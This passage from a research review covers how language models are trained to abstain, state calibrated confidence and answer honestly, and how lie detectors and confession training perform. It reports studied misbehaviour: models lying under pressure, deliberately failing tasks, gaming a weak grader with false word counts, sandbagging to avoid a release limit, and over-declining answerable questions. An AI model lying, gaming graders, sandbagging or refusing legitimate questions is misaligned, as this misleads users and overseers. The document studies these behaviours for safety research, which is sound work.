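The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right. If it can't tell which of its answers are right, its best policy is to decline every question once the threshold exceeds 47%. Qwen3 started with higher accuracy and kept answering.

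Even so, Qwen3's results are less impressive than they look. Before training, when it could answer "I don't know", it got 65% of questions right and 27% wrong. Training with the neutral reward left its errors at 27% and lowered its right answers by almost 10 points. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the drop to 10% wrong at a reward of 0.3 is too large for that.

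Training can also push a model into declining everything when this isn't the best policy. Early on, when the model is still bad at the task, wrong answers outnumber right ones in most groups of replies, so training strengthens abstention almost everywhere. *KARL* (2026) describes how learning stops once all the replies in a group are abstentions, because they all get the same reward and none is better than average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically and recommends rewarding accurate confidence statements instead.

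Training can also fail to teach a model to decline at all. On open-ended maths problems, Granite originally replied "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen. After training, it answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong. Compared with the first version, it lost far more right answers than wrong ones, perhaps because random labels teach a model to decline without teaching it when.

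### A separate model for each penalty

Models would not need any of this training if they could follow a stated scoring rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told each model that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

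The models typically abstained on less than 1% of school maths problems, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions. The penalty had much effect only on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. In one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the penalty, but then gave a wrong number. Newer models respond more to the penalty. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested in early 2026 abstained more often as it rose, though still not enough.

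Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy, *Reinforced Hesitation*, puts the penalty into training. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model for each value of *L*. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,538 difficult competition maths problems:

| Penalty *L* in training | Correctness threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted answers that are right |
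|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered the share of right answers by a further 25. The abstentions also became less selective. The model trained without a penalty could solve 34% of the problems that the *L* = 1 model usually declined and 75% of those that the *L* = 10 model declined.

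The penalty at which a model stops answering almost all questions depends on the subject. On logic puzzles, a smaller Qwen model trained with *L* = 10 got less than 1% wrong and still answered most of the easy ones, while *L* = 20 made it decline everything. On medical questions, *L* = 10 made it decline 99.6%. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 91% likely to be correct, and none of the medical models were that accurate even on the questions they answered.

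An abstention can also be used as a signal to ask another model, a method Mohamadi and colleagues call *cascading*. The *L* = 10 model gets each question first. If it declines, the question goes to the *L* = 5 model, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty. On the maths problems, the full sequence got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.6 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the no-penalty model got 91.1% right, but used ten times as many queries.

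However, the gain over a single model is small. If the sequence stops before the no-penalty model, it answers 88.5% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and declines 4.6%, which is almost the same as using the *L* = 1 model alone. Cascading may be more valuable when the next in line has information the first model lacks, as a much larger model or a human expert might.

When a model declines a question, asking it again helps somewhat because its replies vary. On the logic puzzles, repeating each declined question up to 64 times raised the *L* = 1 model's share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also raised its share of wrong answers from 3% to 7%.

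### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that declines to answer withholds information that some people could use. If it is 60% sure of an answer, one person may be willing to act on that answer while another needs something more reliable. If the model gives its answer and accurately states its confidence, each of them can decide whether to use it.

The usual way to train this is with the *Brier score*, a squared-error penalty. If the model states confidence *q*, it loses (1 − *q*)² when its answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is

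$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a model scores best on average by reporting the true probability. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, the penalty could be the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time would then lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so training would teach it to overstate its confidence.

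The Brier score has a loophole of its own. A model can avoid the penalty altogether by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a reward for being right:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true confidence, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

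If the Brier penalty counts too much relative to the reward for being right, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. When the penalty counts double, for example, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward is safe only if the penalty counts no more than the reward for being right. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards did learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. A logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining is unsafe at any weight, because it penalizes honest attempts at very hard questions too heavily.

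Damani and colleagues' reward is an average of three-outcome rewards, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. In their setup, the model states its confidence, and a computer keeps the answer if the confidence meets a threshold and replaces it with an abstention otherwise. Each threshold has its own three-outcome reward, and the average of these rewards over every threshold from 0 to 100% is exactly *c* − (*q* − *c*)². Training on this average therefore prepares the model for all thresholds at once, and the person using the model can pick one afterwards.

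Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if the confidence figures were random.

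| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Reward for accuracy only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| **Six other tests** | | | |
| Original model | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

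The Brier reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. But stated confidence is still a weak guide to individual answers, because a wrong answer gets a higher stated confidence than a right one about three times in ten.

Wu and colleagues got better rankings in mathematics, where their trained 4-billion-parameter model ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time on 100 very hard problems, compared with 71% for GPT-5. The small model solved only 40% of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 68%, so judging whether an answer is likely to be wrong is partly a separate skill from getting answers right.

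They also trained models to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although they could check only the final answers. In the more successful version, the confidence in the whole solution is the lowest confidence given to any step, so the reward encourages the model to give the weakest step low confidence. This raised the chance of ranking a correct step above an incorrect one from 62% to 79%.

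Stated confidence also has practical weaknesses. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a model may state quite different confidence levels when it gives the same answer twice. The paper proposes training the model so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers don't, then using agreement as the measure of confidence. Models also tend to use a few round numbers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for finer distinctions in confidence and trains the model to answer as many questions as possible without exceeding the error rate the user will accept.

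### Whether caution carries over to new subjects

Developers can't train a model on every subject people will ask about, so it matters whether the caution generalises. In Damani and colleagues' results, the trained model ranked its answers about as well on new tests as on familiar ones. Its calibration error was seven times as large on the new tests, but still much smaller than the original model's.

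In a harder test, Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on mathematics and then asked it the factual questions in SimpleQA. After training, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56%. Its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46, which Wu and colleagues describe as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45. But the model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 46 points means it claimed roughly 50% confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong. The training taught the model something general about uncertainty, but its stated confidence was still much too high to take literally.

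In some cases, models have also applied what they learned about declining to new kinds of questions. The model that Wei and colleagues trained with three outcomes declined only 3% of school maths problems and got 85% right, slightly more than before training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on short medical questions and tested it on long descriptions of patients. With a penalty of 5, the model got 87% of its attempted answers right on the short questions and 86% on the long ones, though it attempted only 7% and 6% of them respectively.

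Another attempt had mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, the component released 31% of the answers, with an error rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the original model's confidence released 20%, with an error rate of 23%. The component also beat the filter on another set of factual questions, but it would have scored higher there by declining to answer any of them.

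In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked small open models whether their own answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert their replies into probabilities, and released only answers above a 75% threshold. When he set up the conversion on a standard trivia test and applied it to questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the system released so many wrong answers that it scored worse than if it had declined every question. When he set up the conversion on the second set of questions and applied it to the trivia test, the system was cautious enough to avoid this. A company that moves a model into a new subject should therefore first check its confidence figures against known answers from that subject.

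### The cost of declining too often

A model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. To find out whether training has taught it more than that, researchers compare its accuracy on the questions it still attempts. *DeclineCraft* (2026) did this for models that answer from retrieved documents, two of which had been fine-tuned to abstain using a method called Trust-Align.

| | Answerable questions it got right | Attempted questions it got right |
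|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model before training | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| After training | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter model before training | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| After training | 24.5% | 57.4% |

After training, both models lost more than half of their right answers, and the answers they still gave were about as reliable as before. The smaller trained model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which the original model had answered correctly. The method was designed for other tasks, so these results test how well it transfers.

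Excessive caution may also drive people away. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, suggests in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers would soon go elsewhere. A company would then lose customers to its competitors if it trained its model to be more careful than theirs.

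The commercial pressure is real, but the 30% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of what people tolerate. How often a careful model declines depends on how hard the questions are and how high the threshold is. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it declined more than half of the questions, but most people rarely ask about such obscure facts. On the competition maths problems, the *L* = 1 model nearly halved its errors by declining only 6% of them. A model can also give its best guess with a low confidence figure instead of declining.

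### Whether one penalty can fit every use

*TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the correctness threshold at 50%. That is stricter than a pub quiz needs and far too lax for a drug dose. Mohamadi and colleagues used logic puzzles to measure how a model scores when the penalty for errors differs from the one it was trained with. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The *L* = 10 model scored 0.56 under the same 20-point penalty.

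Kalai and colleagues reply that the prompt can state the penalty. A pharmacist's software could include an instruction that a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a quiz app could include an instruction for the same model to guess. Vempala says in his talk that the target confidence could change with the context. This requires a model that adjusts its behaviour to the number in the prompt, and the evidence so far is discouraging, at least for small models.

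Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold. Measuring only how often they abstained would not have revealed this.

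Misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the models' problem. Moon also showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Some larger models do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, abstained more as the threshold in its instructions rose. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold.

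Researchers have had limited success training a single model to adjust how often it abstains according to a penalty or threshold given in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on maths problems with a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty, apparently because the changing penalty acted as noise during training. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with random thresholds. Their model declined too often even when the prompt set no penalty for errors, so they turned to having the model state its confidence.

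Moon's attempt shows that this kind of training can be fragile. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, and the model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when he added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered 93% at the 75% threshold.

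Using ordinary software to compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold avoids this problem, because raising the threshold can then never let more answers through, but the method is only as good as the confidence figures. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method against their own models, trained separately for each penalty, on the competition maths problems. At a penalty of 1, the results were similar. At a penalty of 10, both approaches got fewer than 3% of the problems wrong, but the confidence-based system got 43% right and the specially trained model 63%. A hospital that needs a model for one dangerous task therefore has a reason to train it for that task's penalty. A general chatbot answers both quiz questions and dosage questions, which warrant different penalties, so its developer has to rely on stated confidence or on better ways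 of training models to follow the prompt.

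## Testing and training models to say what they believe

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right one. Researchers therefore try to find out what a model believes, check whether its statements match those beliefs, and train it so that they do.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built to separate honesty from accuracy, has 1,500 test items, 500 of which they keep private. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

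1. The model gets a *pressure prompt*, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. For the poverty item, the prompt might ask it to answer reporters on behalf of a politician who has understated the rate.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. For a yes-or-no claim, it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
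3. A second language model works out which answer, if any, each reply commits to. A program then compares the reply under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the facts.

The poverty item could produce any of these results:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie | Accurate |
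| Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the answer is true | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasive | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Below 5% | No belief | Counts as inaccurate |

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can raise it by being evasive. Ren and colleagues listed lie rates for ten models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%, and Grok 2 the highest, at 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the items. No model openly stated its belief on more than 46% of the items, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief on at least 27%.

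These rates describe how models behave when somebody pushes them to lie, which most users don't do. They also leave out answers that mislead without stating a falsehood. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

The 2025 finding that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest has only partly held up. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a later run on seven newer models, but does not name them or give their scores. Most fit the earlier pattern, but two were much more honest than their estimated training compute predicted. Those two were also among the most accurate, so a very capable model can stay honest under pressure.

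How a developer trains a model may matter as much as its size. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put open models under several kinds of pressure to lie. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lied slightly less often than the 80-billion one (20% versus 24%), but the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models lied much more often than the smaller (42% versus 26%).

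### Whether a model trained to lie knows that it is lying

MASK treats a model's answers to neutral prompts as its beliefs, but a prompt can change what a model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson might represent the official story as true throughout the conversation. It would not be lying under the stricter definition in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. That definition requires the model to believe a statement is false when it makes it, because otherwise there would be no signs of lying for a detector to find.

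The same doubt applies to models that researchers train to lie. These are called *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, and researchers need them because they lack real examples of highly capable models lying to hide dangerous goals. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that fine-tuning on synthetic documents sometimes implants a genuine belief and sometimes doesn't. If the model does believe the sky is green, a detector that labels its claim honest is right, but the researchers will count the label as an error.

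Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model had been trained to believe that its user was a woman and to keep this secret, but in tasks where the user's gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. For each hidden behaviour they followed the same procedure:

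1. They wrote instructions describing the behaviour, such as treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.
2. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write about 2,000 questions, some of which called for the behaviour and some of which didn't, and mixed in ordinary trivia.
3. The Qwen model answered the questions with the instructions in its prompt, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
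4. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the reasoning and answers.
5. The researchers removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the corrected text.

Because the models wrote out their reasoning, the researchers could keep only the lies that came with evidence that the model believed otherwise. When a user asked one model whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing. It then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

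But the training text contained reasoning of this kind, so the model might have learned only to imitate it. To check, the researchers set tasks unlike those in training. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" needs a masculine or feminine verb form, depending on the speaker's gender. The models based on the newer Qwen used the gender they had learned in 78% of such tasks, and those based on the older one in 60%. Models trained to deliberately fail English-language maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new ones.

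A perfectly consistent model wouldn't score 100% on these tasks either, because it could often give a suitable answer without using the hidden belief. The larger problem, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, is circularity. Proving that a model secretly holds a belief already requires detecting a lie, so researchers can only build test models whose lies they can expose. The results may not apply to lies they have no way of exposing.

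### How well lie detectors work

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on these models:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the suspect model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- A statement probe reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, while the model gives its answer. A probe is a small classifier, which researchers train on activations from honest and deceptive text.
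- A follow-up probe reads the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied in its last message. The model can deny it, since the activations behind a false "no" may differ from those behind a true one.
- An unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in how the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

In the table, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears. *Ranking* is the chance that a lie gets a more suspicious score than an honest reply. Guessing would score 50% on both. "Prompted" lies are false answers the model gave to trivia questions because its instructions encouraged lying.

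| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Follow-up probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The judge model did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. It had an advantage because it reads the tested model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

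The statement probe was little better than guessing at identifying trained lies, although it still gave a lie a higher score than an honest reply three times in four. The researchers had set its cut-off so that it flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and this cut-off was probably a poor fit for the trained lies. They found a related problem in an influential earlier study, whose probe had caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the published code set the cut-off, the probe caught 73%.

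The follow-up probe's decline has a different cause. Fine-tuning seems to have hidden whatever the probe relied on, because it kept a balanced accuracy of 85% when the researchers gave ordinary Qwen models the gender secret as an instruction instead of fine-tuning them. The statement probe and the unrelated questions did badly even with the instruction, so they may not detect this type of lie at all.

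In tests of prompted lies on 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But even on GLM 5.1, a large Chinese model, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 91%. A detector with that accuracy might catch 91% of lies and wrongly flag 9% of honest statements. In a set of 10,000 statements that includes 100 lies, it would flag 91 lies and 891 honest statements, so only about 9% of the flagged statements would be lies.

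Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "we are 95% sure this model doesn't hold that goal". They think detectors could still help as one of several checks. An auditor who uses a detector to decide which conversations to read first can tolerate many false alarms.

### Lies unlike those in training

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie can recognise other kinds. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings. In some settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally, or gave in to a user's mistaken opinion. In another, a chess-playing model chose a bad move after being told in its instructions that a high rating would lead to its deletion.

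The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie, using half of the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. On the kinds used in training, the chance of ranking a lie above an honest reply rose from 60% to 95%. On new kinds it reached only 70–75%, barely better than asking a model without this training. Neither more training nor more varied data helped.

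The detectors seem to have learned to recognise particular settings. One trained on models that falsely denied an ability also detected deliberately bad chess play, but one trained on factual lies didn't detect lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

A model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In one experiment, researchers put a star next to the correct answer in several example questions, then starred a wrong answer in a new question. Models often chose the starred answer and gave reasons based on the question's content, without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model can't report that influence, however it is trained.

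Another possibility is that some of the "lies" were reflexes. A model unsure of its answer may switch to the user's opinion simply because of the wording. The labels were least reliable in settings like this. GPT-5 reviewed the original labels and changed about a quarter of them overall, but 46% in tests of whether models judge a message differently when they think they wrote it. The last possible explanation is that role-play changed what the model believed, so the detector learned to detect a change of role.

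Asking a large model whether a reply is a lie can work better than training a small model to detect lies. With no detector training, Qwen3-235B rated lies as more likely to be dishonest than honest replies were 98–99% of the time. Some of these lies were easy to spot because the conversation contained an instruction to lie. Models were better at judging whether "the AI" had lied than whether they themselves had, perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in character.

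Probes have similar trouble. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But when the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, probes ranked these sycophantic lies above honest replies only about 55% of the time.

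A probe trained on every kind of lie at once did well on all of them. The activations therefore contain a general sign of falsehood, but researchers need examples of each kind of lie to find it, so such a probe is little help against a kind nobody has anticipated. Post-training may make the problem worse. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements ranked sycophantic lies correctly 74% of the time before post-training and 62% afterwards.

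EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, found that each of five probes gave reversed results on at least one new dataset. Building a detector into training carries a further risk. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that a model trained this way may learn either to be honest or to conceal its lies.

### Fine-tuning on honest replies

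A more direct approach is to train a model on examples of honesty. In November 2025, Anthropic compared several ways of doing this on varied, deliberately dishonest models. The best was to fine-tune them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this raised the average honesty rate across 32 models from 27% to 52%, and adding certain instructions to the prompt raised it to 65%.

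The gain carried over to topics outside the training data. Some models had learned to lie about a specific topic, and they lied about it less after training on honest replies about other topics. But the best combination still left about a third of the answers dishonest.

Anthropic also tested lie detection. When asked to classify its own statements, a model gave lies a higher dishonesty score than honest statements 82% of the time. Using a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier raised this to 88%. Probes and other more elaborate methods did worse, as did adjusting the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty.

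Researchers had made these models dishonest on purpose, and such a fault may be easier to remove than one that arises in a commercial product. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen3 models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

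The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To grade the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's replies and had another model verify the facts. They favoured questions that drew both true and false answers over ones that the models always refused, so the results don't measure how often the models lie in ordinary use.

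Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably:

- The researchers removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, so that the model simply continued a document. In one version, the document showed a censored AI dodging the question and ended just as an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply.
- They put 16 truthful answers to *TruthfulQA* questions in the prompt, all written by the model itself.
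- They fine-tuned the model on honest replies about unrelated subjects.

The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. Having a model continue a document and adding examples are mainly useful to auditors trying to discover what the model knows. Fine-tuning can also change what a model tells ordinary users.

When asked to classify their own replies, the censored models recognised falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. A model can therefore make a false statement about Tiananmen Square and, when asked, identify it as false.

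It is still unclear whether this kind of fine-tuning teaches honesty itself. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models trained on reasoning that ended in either the true answer or a false one. The training changed how the models behaved on other tests, including the censorship questions, but the change was the same whether the answers were true or false. The experiment used different training data from the honesty studies, so it doesn't overturn their results, but researchers should repeat honesty training with false answers to see whether those results depend on the examples being honest.

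### Confessions

Fine-tuning of this kind tries to make the answer itself honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get an honest report even when the answer isn't. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a reward model scores the answer in the usual way, for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness.
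2. A new instruction asks the model for a *confession*. The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, by checking whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are included.
4. Training uses each reward only for its own output, so an admission in the confession never lowers the reward for the answer.

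*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confession training to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward while keeping what it gained by cheating. The confession grader can also make mistakes, so the method depends on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the grader.

Suppose a model must write a difficult piece of software, and it earns one point for an accepted answer and one for an accepted confession. In an example from Barak and colleagues, the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Suppose also that the confession's grader accepts a false denial 50% of the time and a true account 90% of the time.

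| What the model does | Average reward for answer | Average reward for confession |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a real attempt and reports it accurately | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tricks the grader and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tricks the grader and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training will favour tricking the grader and then admitting it. Admitting is the better choice whenever a grader is more likely to accept a true account than a denial. That should usually be true, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly what it did, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. The table also shows that confessions do nothing to discourage cheating, which still earns more than a real attempt.

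OpenAI tested this reasoning with tasks that specified the length of each sentence. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was a weaker model that was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence. It put "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. In its confession, it reported that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that it had failed to meet the requirement.

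As training went on, the weak grader caught fewer of the model's failures to follow the word counts. The same grader scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the idea that admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it. But an admission of biased research or a subtly flawed argument might be much harder to check than an admission of a wrong word count, which is very easy to verify.

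### Results on different kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI also tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and disobedience. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke the rules in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, but if it broke them in a fifth of cases, it failed to confess to 22%.

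Barak and colleagues later examined a slightly improved version of confession training. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the original model's reports were already mostly accurate in those cases. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

Results improved on most of the tests but got worse on the one for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. But a developer who reads only that some answers were wrong might conclude that the model lacked the ability to answer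 correctly.

### Whether this training makes models more honest

A model's confessions may become more accurate because it has become better at finding its mistakes, not because it has become more honest. An experiment by researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind, described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, bears on this question. They fine-tuned a model on only 770 examples of admitting factual errors in answers to simple questions, then gave it hidden objectives in more complex tasks. GPT-4.1 without this training never revealed such an objective when questioned. The trained model almost always reported correctly whether it had one, and it disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the objectives, because the training affected only its reports.

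Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a related technique, introspection adapters, can train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The technique also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

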